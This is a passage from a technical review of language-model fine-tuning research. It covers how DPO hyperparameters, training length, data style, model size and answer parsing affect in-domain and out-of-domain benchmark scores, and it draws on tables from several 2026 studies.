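For the model with 4 billion weights, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, so the best version would beat the worst 84.5% of the time. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, which means it would beat the SFT model 73.3% of the time. With the worst settings, the model scored below the SFT model it started from.

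A single DPO run that scores below its SFT model is therefore weak evidence against DPO. But the 295-point difference may overstate the effect of the settings. Each version was trained only once, so random variation between runs also contributes to the difference, and comparing the highest and lowest scores exaggerates that contribution.

### Why is validation loss a poor guide?

Developers often choose settings by validation loss, which is the training loss computed on examples held back from training. Here it came from 1,300 preference pairs. To test it as a guide, Mahadik and colleagues put the scores from each test on a common scale, averaged them into a total $Z$, and computed the regret of each setting:

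$$\text{regret} = \frac{Z_{\text{best}} - Z}{Z_{\text{best}} - Z_{\text{worst}}}$$

Regret runs from 0 for the best setting to 1 for the worst. The settings with the lowest validation loss had an average regret of 0.62 on four chat tests and 0.50 on seven tests with fixed scoring rules. Picking at random would do about as well if the settings were spread evenly between best and worst. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest validation loss was the worst on the chat tests.

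Low loss does not reliably indicate a high total score, partly because the loss depends directly on β. If a model has widened the gap between two log-ratios by 20, the loss on that pair is $\ln(1+e^{-20\beta})$, which is 0.60 when β is 0.01 and 0.37 when β is 0.04. The model's answers could be identical at both values. Even among settings with the same β, the correlation between low loss and a high total score was −0.67 for the smallest model, 0.67 for the largest and between 0.05 and 0.33 for the other three.

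A deeper reason is that ranking answers differs from writing them, as discussed earlier. Mahadik and colleagues also measured how often the model's implicit reward ranked the training pairs correctly. This ranking accuracy does not change when β alone changes. It was an excellent guide for the two smallest models, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but almost useless for the other three (−0.23, −0.40 and 0.11). Each correlation is based on a handful of learning rates.

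Validation loss predicted test scores better in an earlier search by the same team, which covered a wider range of settings and started from differently trained SFT models. In that search, low loss had an average correlation of 0.67 with scores on the fixed tests and 0.16 with scores on the chat tests. Validation loss may therefore help rule out very bad settings but be of little use for choosing among reasonable ones.

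### Why do tests disagree about the best setting?

The fixed tests covered school science, graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), school mathematics, common sense (two tests), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and instruction following (IFEval). The table shows how similarly the tests in each group ranked the settings. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| Model size | Agreement among chat tests | Agreement among fixed tests | Low validation loss and chat tests | Low validation loss and fixed tests |
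|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.47 | −0.08 |

The chat tests ranked the settings in fairly similar orders, but the fixed tests hardly agreed with one another. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this disagreement. With 10 to 18 settings per model, correlations between random rankings would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 to 0.33, but those between pairs of fixed tests had a standard deviation of 0.37 to 0.64. Some pairs ranked the settings in much the same order and others in nearly the opposite order. The tests require different abilities, and a setting that improves results on one can worsen them on another.

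The chat tests all use a language model as the judge and may share its biases, so their agreement does not show that they are accurate. Replacing the judge with a different model changed the overall rankings little for the four larger models (correlations of 0.90 or more). For the smallest model the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its answers under different settings were too alike to tell apart.

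The choice of test can change the best learning rate tenfold. For the 8B model, 4 × 10⁻⁷ was best on the chat tests and 4 × 10⁻⁶ was best on the fixed tests. A developer who tunes DPO for conversation and then measures question answering may therefore see little improvement, even though a higher rate would have produced more. The higher rate's advantage on the fixed tests is surprising, because higher rates usually move the model further from its reference, which might be expected to damage stored knowledge. But the fixed tests also cover mathematics and instruction following, so they only partly measure knowledge.

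### Why don't good settings carry over to other data?

Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine shared combinations with the same SFT models and tests, but with UltraFeedback, the public dataset used in many of the DPO experiments described earlier. The table gives the best learning rate and β for each dataset across all eleven tests, and the regret from using them on the other dataset.

| Model size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci's best on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback's best on Dolci |
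|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best learning rate on each dataset was the worst on the other. The amount of training may explain some of this. A run on UltraFeedback's 60,000 pairs had about 469 updates, compared with 2,031 on Dolci, and a higher learning rate could make up for fewer updates. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. The best rate for UltraFeedback may also be higher than any tested, since the highest one tested always did best.

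This complicates any experiment that trains one model on several datasets with the same settings. A dataset that seems to transfer poorly might have transferred better with a different learning rate.

Settings did not carry over reliably between models either. The best setting for the 1.7B model was almost the worst for the 4B model, while the best one for the 0.6B model had a regret of only 0.29 on the much larger 8B model. The nine combinations sometimes ranked in roughly opposite order on Qwen and Llama models of similar size.

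Short trial runs on the target model and data were a better guide. After about 30% of training on Dolci, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. But no single stopping point was reliable for every model. In the 1.7B model's UltraFeedback runs, the correlation on the chat tests was 0.08 after 96 updates and 0.72 after 144.

### A dip and a recovery during SFT

Training length can matter even more in SFT. Ren and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the answers, with long reasoning before each final solution, and the researchers kept only the answers that reached the right result.

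They first trained for one pass through the data, as an earlier study had done, and reproduced its result. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, but the GPQA-Diamond score rose by less than 3 points and the IFEval score fell by almost 10. They then trained for eight passes and tested the model along the way. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Test | Before SFT | 20 updates | 80 updates (one pass) | 640 updates (eight passes) |
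|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (in-domain) | 14.7 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 66.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 61.8 | 40.8 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

Every out-of-domain score fell sharply within 20 updates but later rose above its starting level. In the paper's main comparison, the GPQA-Diamond score rose from 44.1% to 63.3%. The appendix gives the starting score as 41.8%, but the gain is large either way. The IFEval score was still below its starting level after one pass, so stopping there would have shown negative transfer.

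The low scores came with long answers. The average response to a GPQA question grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300 after 20 updates, then shrank to 9,000 by the end of training. Ren and colleagues argue that the model first copies surface features of long reasoning, such as its length and frequent restarts, and only later learns to use long reasoning to solve problems. Early in training, for example, the model wrote at length about a geometry problem, repeatedly stated that its approach was failing and ran out of space without giving an answer. Later in training, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, found the error by checking against a second method and corrected it.

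Lowering the learning rate to 1 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the usual rate, made Ren and colleagues' one-pass results worse, with IFEval falling from 64.2% to 40.5%. Their pretrained model had to go through the dip, and slower training prolonged it. Joshi and colleagues, by contrast, largely avoided out-of-domain losses by lowering the learning rate and batch size. Their models already followed instructions and had little to gain outside the training domain, so smaller changes were safer.

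Longer training could help because the model sees each example again or because it makes more updates. To separate these effects, the researchers compared two runs of 640 updates, with 32 examples per update. Repetition helped more than variety: eight passes through about 2,500 examples brought GPQA-Diamond accuracy to 59.9%, while one pass through all 20,480 brought it to 46.8%. However, Gekhman and colleagues found that many passes through facts the model did not already know reduced accuracy. Repeating a worked solution may strengthen reasoning that applies elsewhere, whereas repeating an unfamiliar fact mainly teaches the model that fact.

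Not every model recovered fully. The IFEval score of IBM's Granite-4.1-8B fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and had risen to only 42.3% by the end, although its GPQA-Diamond score rose from 31.6% to 50.2%. Smaller Qwen3 models also gained less. Safety got worse as reasoning improved. Qwen3-14B fully complied with 20.0% of harmful requests in a test set before training and 53.7% afterwards.

### Can better answers to the same questions prevent the loss?

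Ren and colleagues also changed the training data while keeping the eight-pass schedule. One version removed the long reasoning and kept only the final step-by-step solution. Another paired the same questions with short human-written solutions, some of which skipped steps, from the public collection NuminaMath. A third replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

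| Training answers | MATH500 (in-domain) | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning and solution | 95.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Solution only | 82.4 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solution | 74.8 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

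With the human-written solutions, every score in the table fell, including mathematics. More training did not bring the recovery seen with long reasoning. The fall in GPQA-Diamond is not certain on its own, because the test has only 198 questions and a score near 40% has a standard error of about 3 points. The programming score fell by almost half, which is much stronger evidence.

The researchers attribute the damage to low-quality solutions. But the better solutions also came from a different writer, a Qwen model, and their style was probably closer to what Qwen3-14B would have written itself. Testing correct, complete human solutions would show whether quality or familiarity of style matters more.

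Countdown contains no science, yet training on it improved GPQA-Diamond scores more than training on short mathematics solutions did. The model probably carried over a procedure of trying something, checking it, and going back if it fails. This procedure did not help it follow instructions, and its IFEval score fell by about 3 points.

### When does more training become too much?

Ren and colleagues wanted to find out when extra training does harm, so they doubled the number of passes to sixteen. The learning rate normally shrinks towards zero during a run, which makes the last updates very small. In two of the new runs, they held the rate constant.

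| Passes and learning rate | AIME24 (in-domain) | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 14.7 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| 8, shrinking from 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| 16, shrinking from 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 68.7 | 63.3 | 58.0 | 65.6 |
| 16, constant at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64.7 | 62.3 | 54.7 | 60.9 |
| 16, constant at 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 37.0 | 49.7 | 30.9 | 49.5 |

Doubling the number of passes over the training data did little harm while the learning rate still shrank. Only the high constant learning rate caused broad damage, and it hurt in-domain mathematics too. In that run, the AIME24 score peaked at 56.7% after 320 updates and then fell by almost 20 points. Scores also became unstable. GPQA-Diamond was 42.3% after 960 updates, 57.2% after 1,120 and 49.7% after 1,280. A tester could therefore have reported almost no gain or a large one, depending on the checkpoint.

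Very long responses reappeared as scores fell, which could serve as a warning sign. In-domain accuracy also fell, so a developer could have caught this kind of overfitting without out-of-domain tests.

### An early peak and a slow decline

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* reports the opposite order of events. Its main experiment uses a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. For the cards 5, 4, 10 and 7, one answer is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-domain test.

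The model learned the answer format within the first 50 checkpoints. Llama's out-of-domain accuracy peaked at checkpoint 140 and declined until training ended at checkpoint 1,100, while its in-domain accuracy kept rising and in-domain test loss kept falling. Qwen2.5-7B's out-of-domain accuracy peaked at checkpoint 120. A developer who watched only in-domain results would not see this decline, although they would see the overfitting in Ren and colleagues' most aggressive run.

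The researchers then looked for the cause in Llama's weights. They split each weight matrix into singular vectors (the directions it responds to) and singular values (the strengths of those responses). Putting back the early checkpoint's singular vectors in the first ten or last five layers restored out-of-domain accuracy, while putting back its singular values made almost no difference. The same treatment changed Qwen's out-of-domain accuracy little, so this may not be a general mechanism.

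A further experiment tested whether the decline occurs outside such games. It used SFT on mathematics solutions from Open-R1, a public reasoning project, and compared the checkpoint that had the highest out-of-domain average with the last one.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, best | Qwen2.5-7B, last | Qwen2.5-3B, best | Qwen2.5-3B, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 33.93 | 32.80 | 27.01 | 30.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.14 | 65.71 | 52.86 | 45.71 |
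| SuperGPQA | 27.65 | 26.42 | 18.27 | 19.26 |
| TruthfulQA | 66.96 | 59.50 | 59.94 | 49.42 |
| IFEval | 61.37 | 52.13 | 54.16 | 47.32 |
| Safety | 74.50 | 70.10 | 65.90 | 59.60 |
| Average | 55.26 | 51.11 | 46.36 | 41.98 |

The average falls by about 4 points in both models, but two-thirds of the larger model's decline comes from IFEval and TruthfulQA. The larger model's scores on the three exams barely change, and two of the three rise in the smaller model. All the MMLU-Pro scores are multiples of one-seventieth, which suggests a sample of 70 questions. If so, the larger model's decline on MMLU-Pro is a difference of one question.

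The comparison is also biased towards finding a decline. When scores vary at random between checkpoints, the best one will beat the last even if performance hasn't really declined. Both columns come from fine-tuned models, so the last checkpoint could still be better than the starting model.

### Can both findings be right?

In the card game, the test contradicts the training data. A model that has fully learned that a king counts as 10 will make mistakes when the test counts it as 13, and further training reinforces the wrong rule. Mathematics solutions don't contradict the science in GPQA-Diamond, and checking one's work is useful in both subjects. The card game therefore involves a label shift, while the move from mathematics to science is closer to a covariate shift.

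The training answers also differ. The card game's answers follow a fixed pattern that the model picks up quickly, so most of the training happens after the model has learned the useful part. The long reasoning in Ren and colleagues' experiment takes hundreds of updates to learn. Early checkpoints therefore tend to be the best in the card game and the worst in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

These differences do not explain the Open-R1 result, which also involved mathematical reasoning, but the timing of the last checkpoint might. Ren and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 59.4% on IFEval after 10 updates, 58.2% after 80 and 68.4% after 640. If they had stopped after 80 updates, the score after 10 would have been the highest of any fine-tuned checkpoint, and they too could have reported an early peak. A run that is too aggressive can also make the score peak in the middle of training and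 decline by the end.

The results also conflict less than their headlines suggest. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA-Diamond rose from 26.9% to 35.9%, but IFEval fell slightly, from 41.1% to 40.2%. In both studies, instruction following held up less well than exam performance. Training the same model on both datasets, with the same tests and a long enough schedule, would show how much disagreement remains.

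### Lost ability or an unreadable answer?

A score depends on whether the model reaches the right answer and whether the scoring program can find it. If the program can read a share $r$ of the answers and a share $a$ of those is correct, the score is $a \times r$. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly scores 60% when the program can read every answer, but 54% when it can't read a tenth of them. The score drops by 6 points even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

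Results can also depend heavily on the parser, the program that extracts a model's decision from its response. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) examines abstention, or when a model should decline to answer. Models had to answer, search the web or decline when given questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether the price of Bitcoin will be higher in 30 days. A strict parser accepted only a line beginning with "DECISION:". A semantic parser also accepted "RESPONSE:" and a few equivalents, because models often wrote those instead. For some combinations of model and condition, the two parsers gave results 100 percentage points apart.

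If fine-tuning gives a model's answers a layout that the parser can read on the in-domain test but not on the others, the measured score will rise on the in-domain test and fall on the others. Removing the unreadable answers is not a safe fix, because it discards the responses most likely to be malformed. Aggarwal counted them in the total and reported results from both parsers.

A required format can also change what a model is able to do, and no parser can correct for that. Aggarwal fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights to decline unanswerable questions, using 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The model then declined or deferred on all 40 of the original cases, and the behaviour carried over to three new domains. But the model stopped doing this when the response format left no room for reasoning. All 528 responses contained some reasoning when the format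 left room for it, but none of the 288 responses did when it left none. In that format, the model gave confident wrong answers to questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

Unfinished answers probably account for much of the early dip in Ren and colleagues' experiments. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so a model with no knowledge of science could still score about 25% by guessing, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.6% after 20 updates. Its responses averaged 30,600 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so most must have come close to the limit, and many probably reached it before giving an answer.

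The later gain could also come partly from format. The training prompts asked for the final answer in a marked box, as did the GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro prompts, so mathematics training also taught the model to answer these tests in the required form. The version trained on solutions without long reasoning had the same practice with the box, but its GPQA-Diamond score rose by only 4 points, compared with 19 for the version trained on long reasoning, so the effect of format on that test is probably no more than about 4 points.

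## Do small models respond differently from large ones?

Small models often respond differently from large ones, but not in a consistent direction. After SFT on long mathematical reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters improved at science, programming and general exams, while one with 1.7 billion improved on few tests and often wrote until it reached its output limit. Yet when models were trained to classify bank customers' requests, one with 0.6 billion parameters gained far more than one with 4 billion. Most comparisons also changed something besides size, such as the training data or the learning rate, so they are weak evidence that size caused the differences.

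### The same training at four sizes

In the clearest comparison, Ren and colleagues repeated their eight-pass training on long mathematical reasoning with four sizes of Qwen3, keeping the data and settings the same. The table shows the change in each score in percentage points.

| Test | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (in-domain) | −2.7 | +15.4 | +13.3 | +17.3 |
| AIME24 (in-domain) | −0.7 | +19.7 | +35.7 | +51.3 |
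| GPQA-Diamond | −4.9 | +23.3 | +11.0 | +21.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | +11.7 | +29.3 | +14.3 | +12.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | −2.1 | +3.8 | +1.9 | +17.6 |
| IFEval | −1.3 | −1.5 | +1.8 | +4.7 |
| Tokens per GPQA-Diamond answer, after training | 28,200 | 18,800 | 14,000 | 9,000 |

The 1.7B model did slightly worse on five of the six tests, including both in-domain ones, so its problem was as much failing to learn from the data as failing to transfer. The paper describes this model's gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks, but its score rose by 11.7 points on MMLU-Pro and by 17.6 on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot false statements.

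Gains did not grow steadily with model size. The 4B model gained the most on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, partly because it started so low. It initially scored 14.6% on GPQA-Diamond, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. Some of its 23-point gain probably came from learning to finish its answers.

The most useful kind of training answer depended on model size too. Ren and colleagues also trained each model on the version of the data that kept only the final solutions.

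| Model | GPQA, before | GPQA, long reasoning | GPQA, solution only | MMLU-Pro, before | MMLU-Pro, long reasoning | MMLU-Pro, solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 14.3 | 9.4 | 27.1 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 35.6 |
| 4B | 14.6 | 37.9 | 38.2 | 35.5 | 64.8 | 59.0 |
| 8B | 37.5 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 55.2 | 69.5 | 60.9 |
| 14B | 41.8 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 61.8 | 74.4 | 69.1 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the 14B model scored 15 points higher after training on long reasoning than after training on short solutions. The 4B model scored the same with either, and the 1.7B model scored almost 18 points lower with long reasoning. The 1.7B model's 27.1% with short solutions is close to guessing, so they may have taught it only to give an answer, though its 35.6% on MMLU-Pro is well above guessing. A developer who trained this model only on long reasoning could conclude that SFT on mathematics damages its science answers,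 when training on short solutions to the same problems would have avoided the loss.

### Copying the style of reasoning

Ren and colleagues argue that larger models learn the procedure behind long reasoning, while smaller ones learn mainly to write at length. On one number theory problem, the 1.7B model found the right candidates early but then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the token limit. The 14B model checked each candidate, confirmed the result by another method and stopped. When asked how to learn badminton, the small model kept restarting its explanation and brought in terms from tennis.

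They also compared the probabilities that the trained models gave to each token in 11 long training answers, about 122,000 tokens in all. The 14B model gave a higher probability than the small model did to 89.2% of the tokens. Its large advantages were often on words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which suggests that the small model had not learned when to change course.

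This evidence is weaker than the examples make it seem. The researchers ranked words by how many large advantages each had, without adjusting for how often the word appeared, and "therefore" appears often in any long solution. They also compared the models only after training, and the 14B model was probably better at predicting such text from the start.

The number of weights is also a poor measure of what a model can learn. When Ren and colleagues trained models on Countdown, an arithmetic game, InternLM2.5-20B gained only 0.8 points on MATH500, while the smaller Qwen3-4B gained 13. InternLM had started lower (53.7% against 70.8%). The researchers conclude that a model needs enough prior knowledge to apply a new procedure, but they use "capability" to mean both size and what a model learned in pretraining. Their size comparison therefore does not show whether size or pretraining held the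 1.7B model back.

More training might have helped the small model. Its MMLU-Pro answers were still getting shorter late in training, although its GPQA-Diamond answers had stayed near 28,000 tokens since the first pass. The researchers trained only the 14B model for sixteen passes.

### What DPO adds at different sizes

In the smallest models, DPO has added very little to good SFT. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. For DPO, they used the correct label as the preferred answer and the incorrect label as the rejected one.

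| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87 |
| DPO only | 89.46 |
| Three passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77 |
| Nine passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05 |

DPO improved the best SFT model by 0.18 points. With 40,430 test examples, each score has a standard error of about 0.15 points. The researchers ran each version once and chose the best checkpoint using the same test examples.

The task itself leaves DPO little to add. Let $z$ be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the incorrect one. With only two labels, the probability of the correct one is $\sigma(z)$, so the two losses are

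$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta z)$$

The paper's DPO formula leaves out the reference model. Including it would subtract a constant from $z$ for each example, but training would still only push $z$ upwards. Likelihood displacement is also impossible with only two labels, because any probability that the wrong label loses must go to the right one. The small gain is therefore explained more by the task having two labels than by the model being small.

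Choosing full fine-tuning over LoRA mattered more than adding DPO in this study. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.2 points with SFT alone and by 1.6 points when DPO followed. In a later experiment with a 0.6B model, described below, LoRA roughly matched full fine-tuning. Feng and Yang tested only in-domain examples, so their results do not show whether LoRA's smaller changes to the model would have preserved more ability outside that domain.

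The benefit of preference training can appear to grow with size among somewhat larger models. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions, most of them built from the public Light-R1 collection. They used noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), a relative of DPO that scores each answer separately. Average accuracy on eight mathematics tests rose by 0.5 points for the 1.5B model, 0.9 for the 3B model and 1.6 for the 7B model.

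One of those tests has only 30 problems and another has only 40. Without them, the average gains are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 points, which show no clear trend. The models also had different starting points, because only the 7B model had first gone through SFT on 76,000 Light-R1 examples. On general exam questions, the 1.5B model's average rose by 1.8 points, more than its gain in mathematics. This is a small sign of positive transfer, but the researchers reported these exams only for the 1.5B model.

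*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference when it used SFT and then DPO to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to answer financial questions by looking up data with software tools. Another language model rated their final answers from 1 to 5, and an F1 score measured how well they chose tools.

| Measure | 8B, SFT | 8B, then DPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
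| Choice of tools (F1) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Quality of final answer | 2.52 | 2.35 | 1.93 | 2.71 |
| Ended without an answer | 10.2% | 16.3% | 43.9% | 5.8% |

DPO slightly harmed the 8B model and greatly helped the 32B one. Cao and colleagues attribute this to capacity. The smaller model chose tools less accurately, and after DPO it used them more often (7.0 times per question, up from 5.8). The results of poorly chosen lookups filled its context window, so it ran out of room before answering.

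But the 32B model had more room to improve, since SFT had left it unable to finish almost half of its answers. If every unfinished answer received the lowest rating, the finished ones averaged about 2.7 before DPO and 2.8 after it. Most of the improvement would then have come from finishing more answers.

SFT settings may have caused the 32B model's difficulty. It was trained with five times the 8B model's learning rate and about half as many passes through the data. The preference pairs also differed. In each pair, a leading commercial model wrote the preferred attempt and the fine-tuned model wrote the rejected one. A model that often failed to finish would therefore produce many pairs with one finished and one unfinished attempt, and DPO could learn that difference easily.

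### Lost format at 8B and 30B

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted two sizes of Qwen3 model to Cantonese, and both became less accurate on exam questions. The smaller model had 8 billion weights. The larger, 30B-A3B, had 30 billion but used only about 3 billion for each token. The SFT data contained instructions, translations, code and reasoning, while the test had multiple-choice questions about Hong Kong, the Cantonese language and general academic subjects.

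| Stage | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 69.5 | 74.4 |
| After SFT | 49.0 | 61.9 |
| After DPO | 59.2 | 64.2 |

SFT lowered the 8B model's score by 20.5 points, and DPO recovered 10.2 of them. The larger model lost 12.5 points and recovered 2.3. The two models failed in different ways, although these figures alone suggest that SFT harms the smaller model more and that DPO reverses more of the harm.

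The 8B model left its reasoning section empty in 64.5% of responses to a large set of prompts, compared with 13.2% for the 30B model. It learned to do this because the developers had removed the reasoning from a quarter of its training examples so that it could still give quick answers. The 30B model's training data kept all the reasoning. In the DPO pairs, a judge model favoured answers with complete reasoning. DPO restored the reasoning section, and accuracy rose in every subject group.

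The 30B model had the opposite problem. It reasoned about every question but sometimes failed to stop, and 24.9% of its responses reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. On one algebra question it found the right answer within 7,000 tokens, then produced another 9,000 expressing doubt about it. Its scores dropped by 23 points on MMLU but changed little on Hong Kong culture and Cantonese language, which makes a general loss of knowledge unlikely. Later reinforcement learning brought its average back to within 1.2 points of where it began.

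DPO also introduced a new format problem. The test required a single letter as the answer, and its scoring program checked for that letter at the start of the response. The share of the 30B model's responses that contained only a letter fell from 99% before SFT to 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO. Cheng and colleagues had required the preferred answer in each pair to be longer than the rejected one, which trained the model to write more even when told to give one letter. The scores after DPO therefore understate the models' knowledge, by an unknown amount that may differ between the two sizes.

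### A small model that gained more

Smaller models can also gain more than larger ones. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3.5-4B to choose from a list of options. In Banking77, one in-domain test, the model must choose which of 77 categories a bank customer's request belongs to. JevBench, an out-of-domain test, is a varied set of 231 decisions. They tried several training sets, including one with only customer requests and a mixed one that added reasoning questions and long documents. The table gives each model's starting score and the change in points.

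| Test | 0.6B, start | 0.6B, mixed | 0.6B, requests only | 4B, start | 4B, mixed | 4B, requests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (in-domain) | 22.2 | +38.3 | +41.8 | 69.0 | +6.2 | +7.7 |
| MMLU | 46.8 | +1.1 | −1.6 | 77.1 | +0.2 | −4.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 22.2 | −1.8 | −4.4 | 47.1 | −1.2 | −3.9 |
| TriviaQA | 4.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 41.3 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| JevBench | 56.7 | +1.3 | −3.0 | 81.4 | −1.3 | −6.5 |

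Model size made a large difference to in-domain gains but almost none to out-of-domain gains. With mixed training, the small model's accuracy on Banking77 rose from 22.2% to 60.5%, while out-of-domain scores hardly moved for either model. On JevBench, a change of 1.3 points is only three questions.

Li and Wagle attribute the small model's improvement partly to learning the required format. The model more likely learned how to match a request to one item in a long numbered list, a skill the larger model already had. Learning to write answers in a readable format cannot explain the improvement, because the main scoring method compared the probabilities of the 77 listed options, so every answer was readable. The untrained model also scored almost the same (21.9%) when it wrote its answers freely.

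Training on customer requests alone reduced most out-of-domain scores at both sizes, but which model lost more depends on the measure. On MMLU, the 4B model lost more points, but both models lost 7–8% of their margin above the 25% expected from guessing. On MMLU-Pro, the two lost similar numbers of points, but the small model lost over a third of its margin above guessing and the larger one about a tenth. Training on customer requests alone also ran for about eight times as many updates as training on mixed data, so the narrow data may not be the only cause. The two models also come from different generations of Qwen, so they differ in more than size.

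### Knowledge, capacity, room to improve or settings?

Of these studies, only those by Ren and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Li and Wagle measured out-of-domain question answering at more than one model size. Feng and Yang tested paraphrase detection, and Cao and colleagues tested tool use on questions from the same pool as their training data. Only Ren and colleagues kept both the training data and the model generation the same across sizes. Even their results fit several explanations, and telling these apart would require different experiments.

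A small model may know less than a large one, so that more of the facts in the same training set are new to it, as they were for the smaller Llama model in the closed-book experiments. To test this, researchers could choose the training facts separately for each model so that both already know the same share, or supply the necessary facts with each test question. If the small model then gained as much as the large one, missing knowledge would be the likely cause of the difference.

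A model lacks capacity if it cannot learn the procedure even when it has the facts. Countdown can test this because the game needs almost no knowledge. If a 1.7B model trained on Countdown solved new puzzles but still failed at science, it would have learned the procedure but lacked the knowledge to use it elsewhere. If it also failed on new puzzles, capacity would be the better explanation. Another test would give the same fine-tuning to a fully pretrained small model and an early pretraining checkpoint of a large model that initially scores no higher. If the large model improved more, that would suggest that size itself matters.

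Ren and colleagues' result at 1.7B is the opposite of what room to improve would predict, since the model with the lowest scores should gain the most. Room to improve explains the Banking77 result better, but not fully. Mixed training removed 49% of the small model's errors on that test and only 20% of the larger model's, so the small model did not gain more just because it had more errors to remove. Low starting scores can also come from unreadable or unfinished answers. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 3.9% to 38.0% on MATH500 under the same long-reasoning training, but its answers before training averaged 29,200 tokens, close to the limit. Testing each model before training with solved examples in the prompt, or making it choose from a set of options, would show how much of such a gain is new ability.

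Unsuitable training settings are the easiest explanation to test, but few of these studies ruled them out. Ren and colleagues used one learning rate for all four model sizes, although Mahadik and colleagues found that the best rate for DPO changes with model size. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they continued pretraining on Cantonese text. At the learning rate they used for the 8B model, the 30B model scored lower than before this training, and it did best at half that rate. Cheng and colleagues did not search for the best settings for SFT or DPO.

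A fair comparison would try the same number of settings for each model size, choose among them on a separate set of questions and repeat the final run several times. It would also need tests with known answers, because two judges disagreed on how to rank the settings of a 0.6B model. If the 1.7B model still wrote until it reached the length limit under the best settings found for it, the learning rate would probably not be the cause.

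## Is the training method at fault, or the data?

Both the training method and the data matter, but the data explains much of the poor transfer that researchers have blamed on SFT. With varied prompts and many different answers in a style close to the model's own, SFT can transfer about as well as reinforcement learning. But the best such answers came from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Training a model on its own attempts does not guarantee good transfer either. One such method lowered scores outside the training subject by as much as 17 points. Most of this evidence comes from puzzles, mathematics and science exams, and little of it from closed-book factual questions.

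### The claim that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

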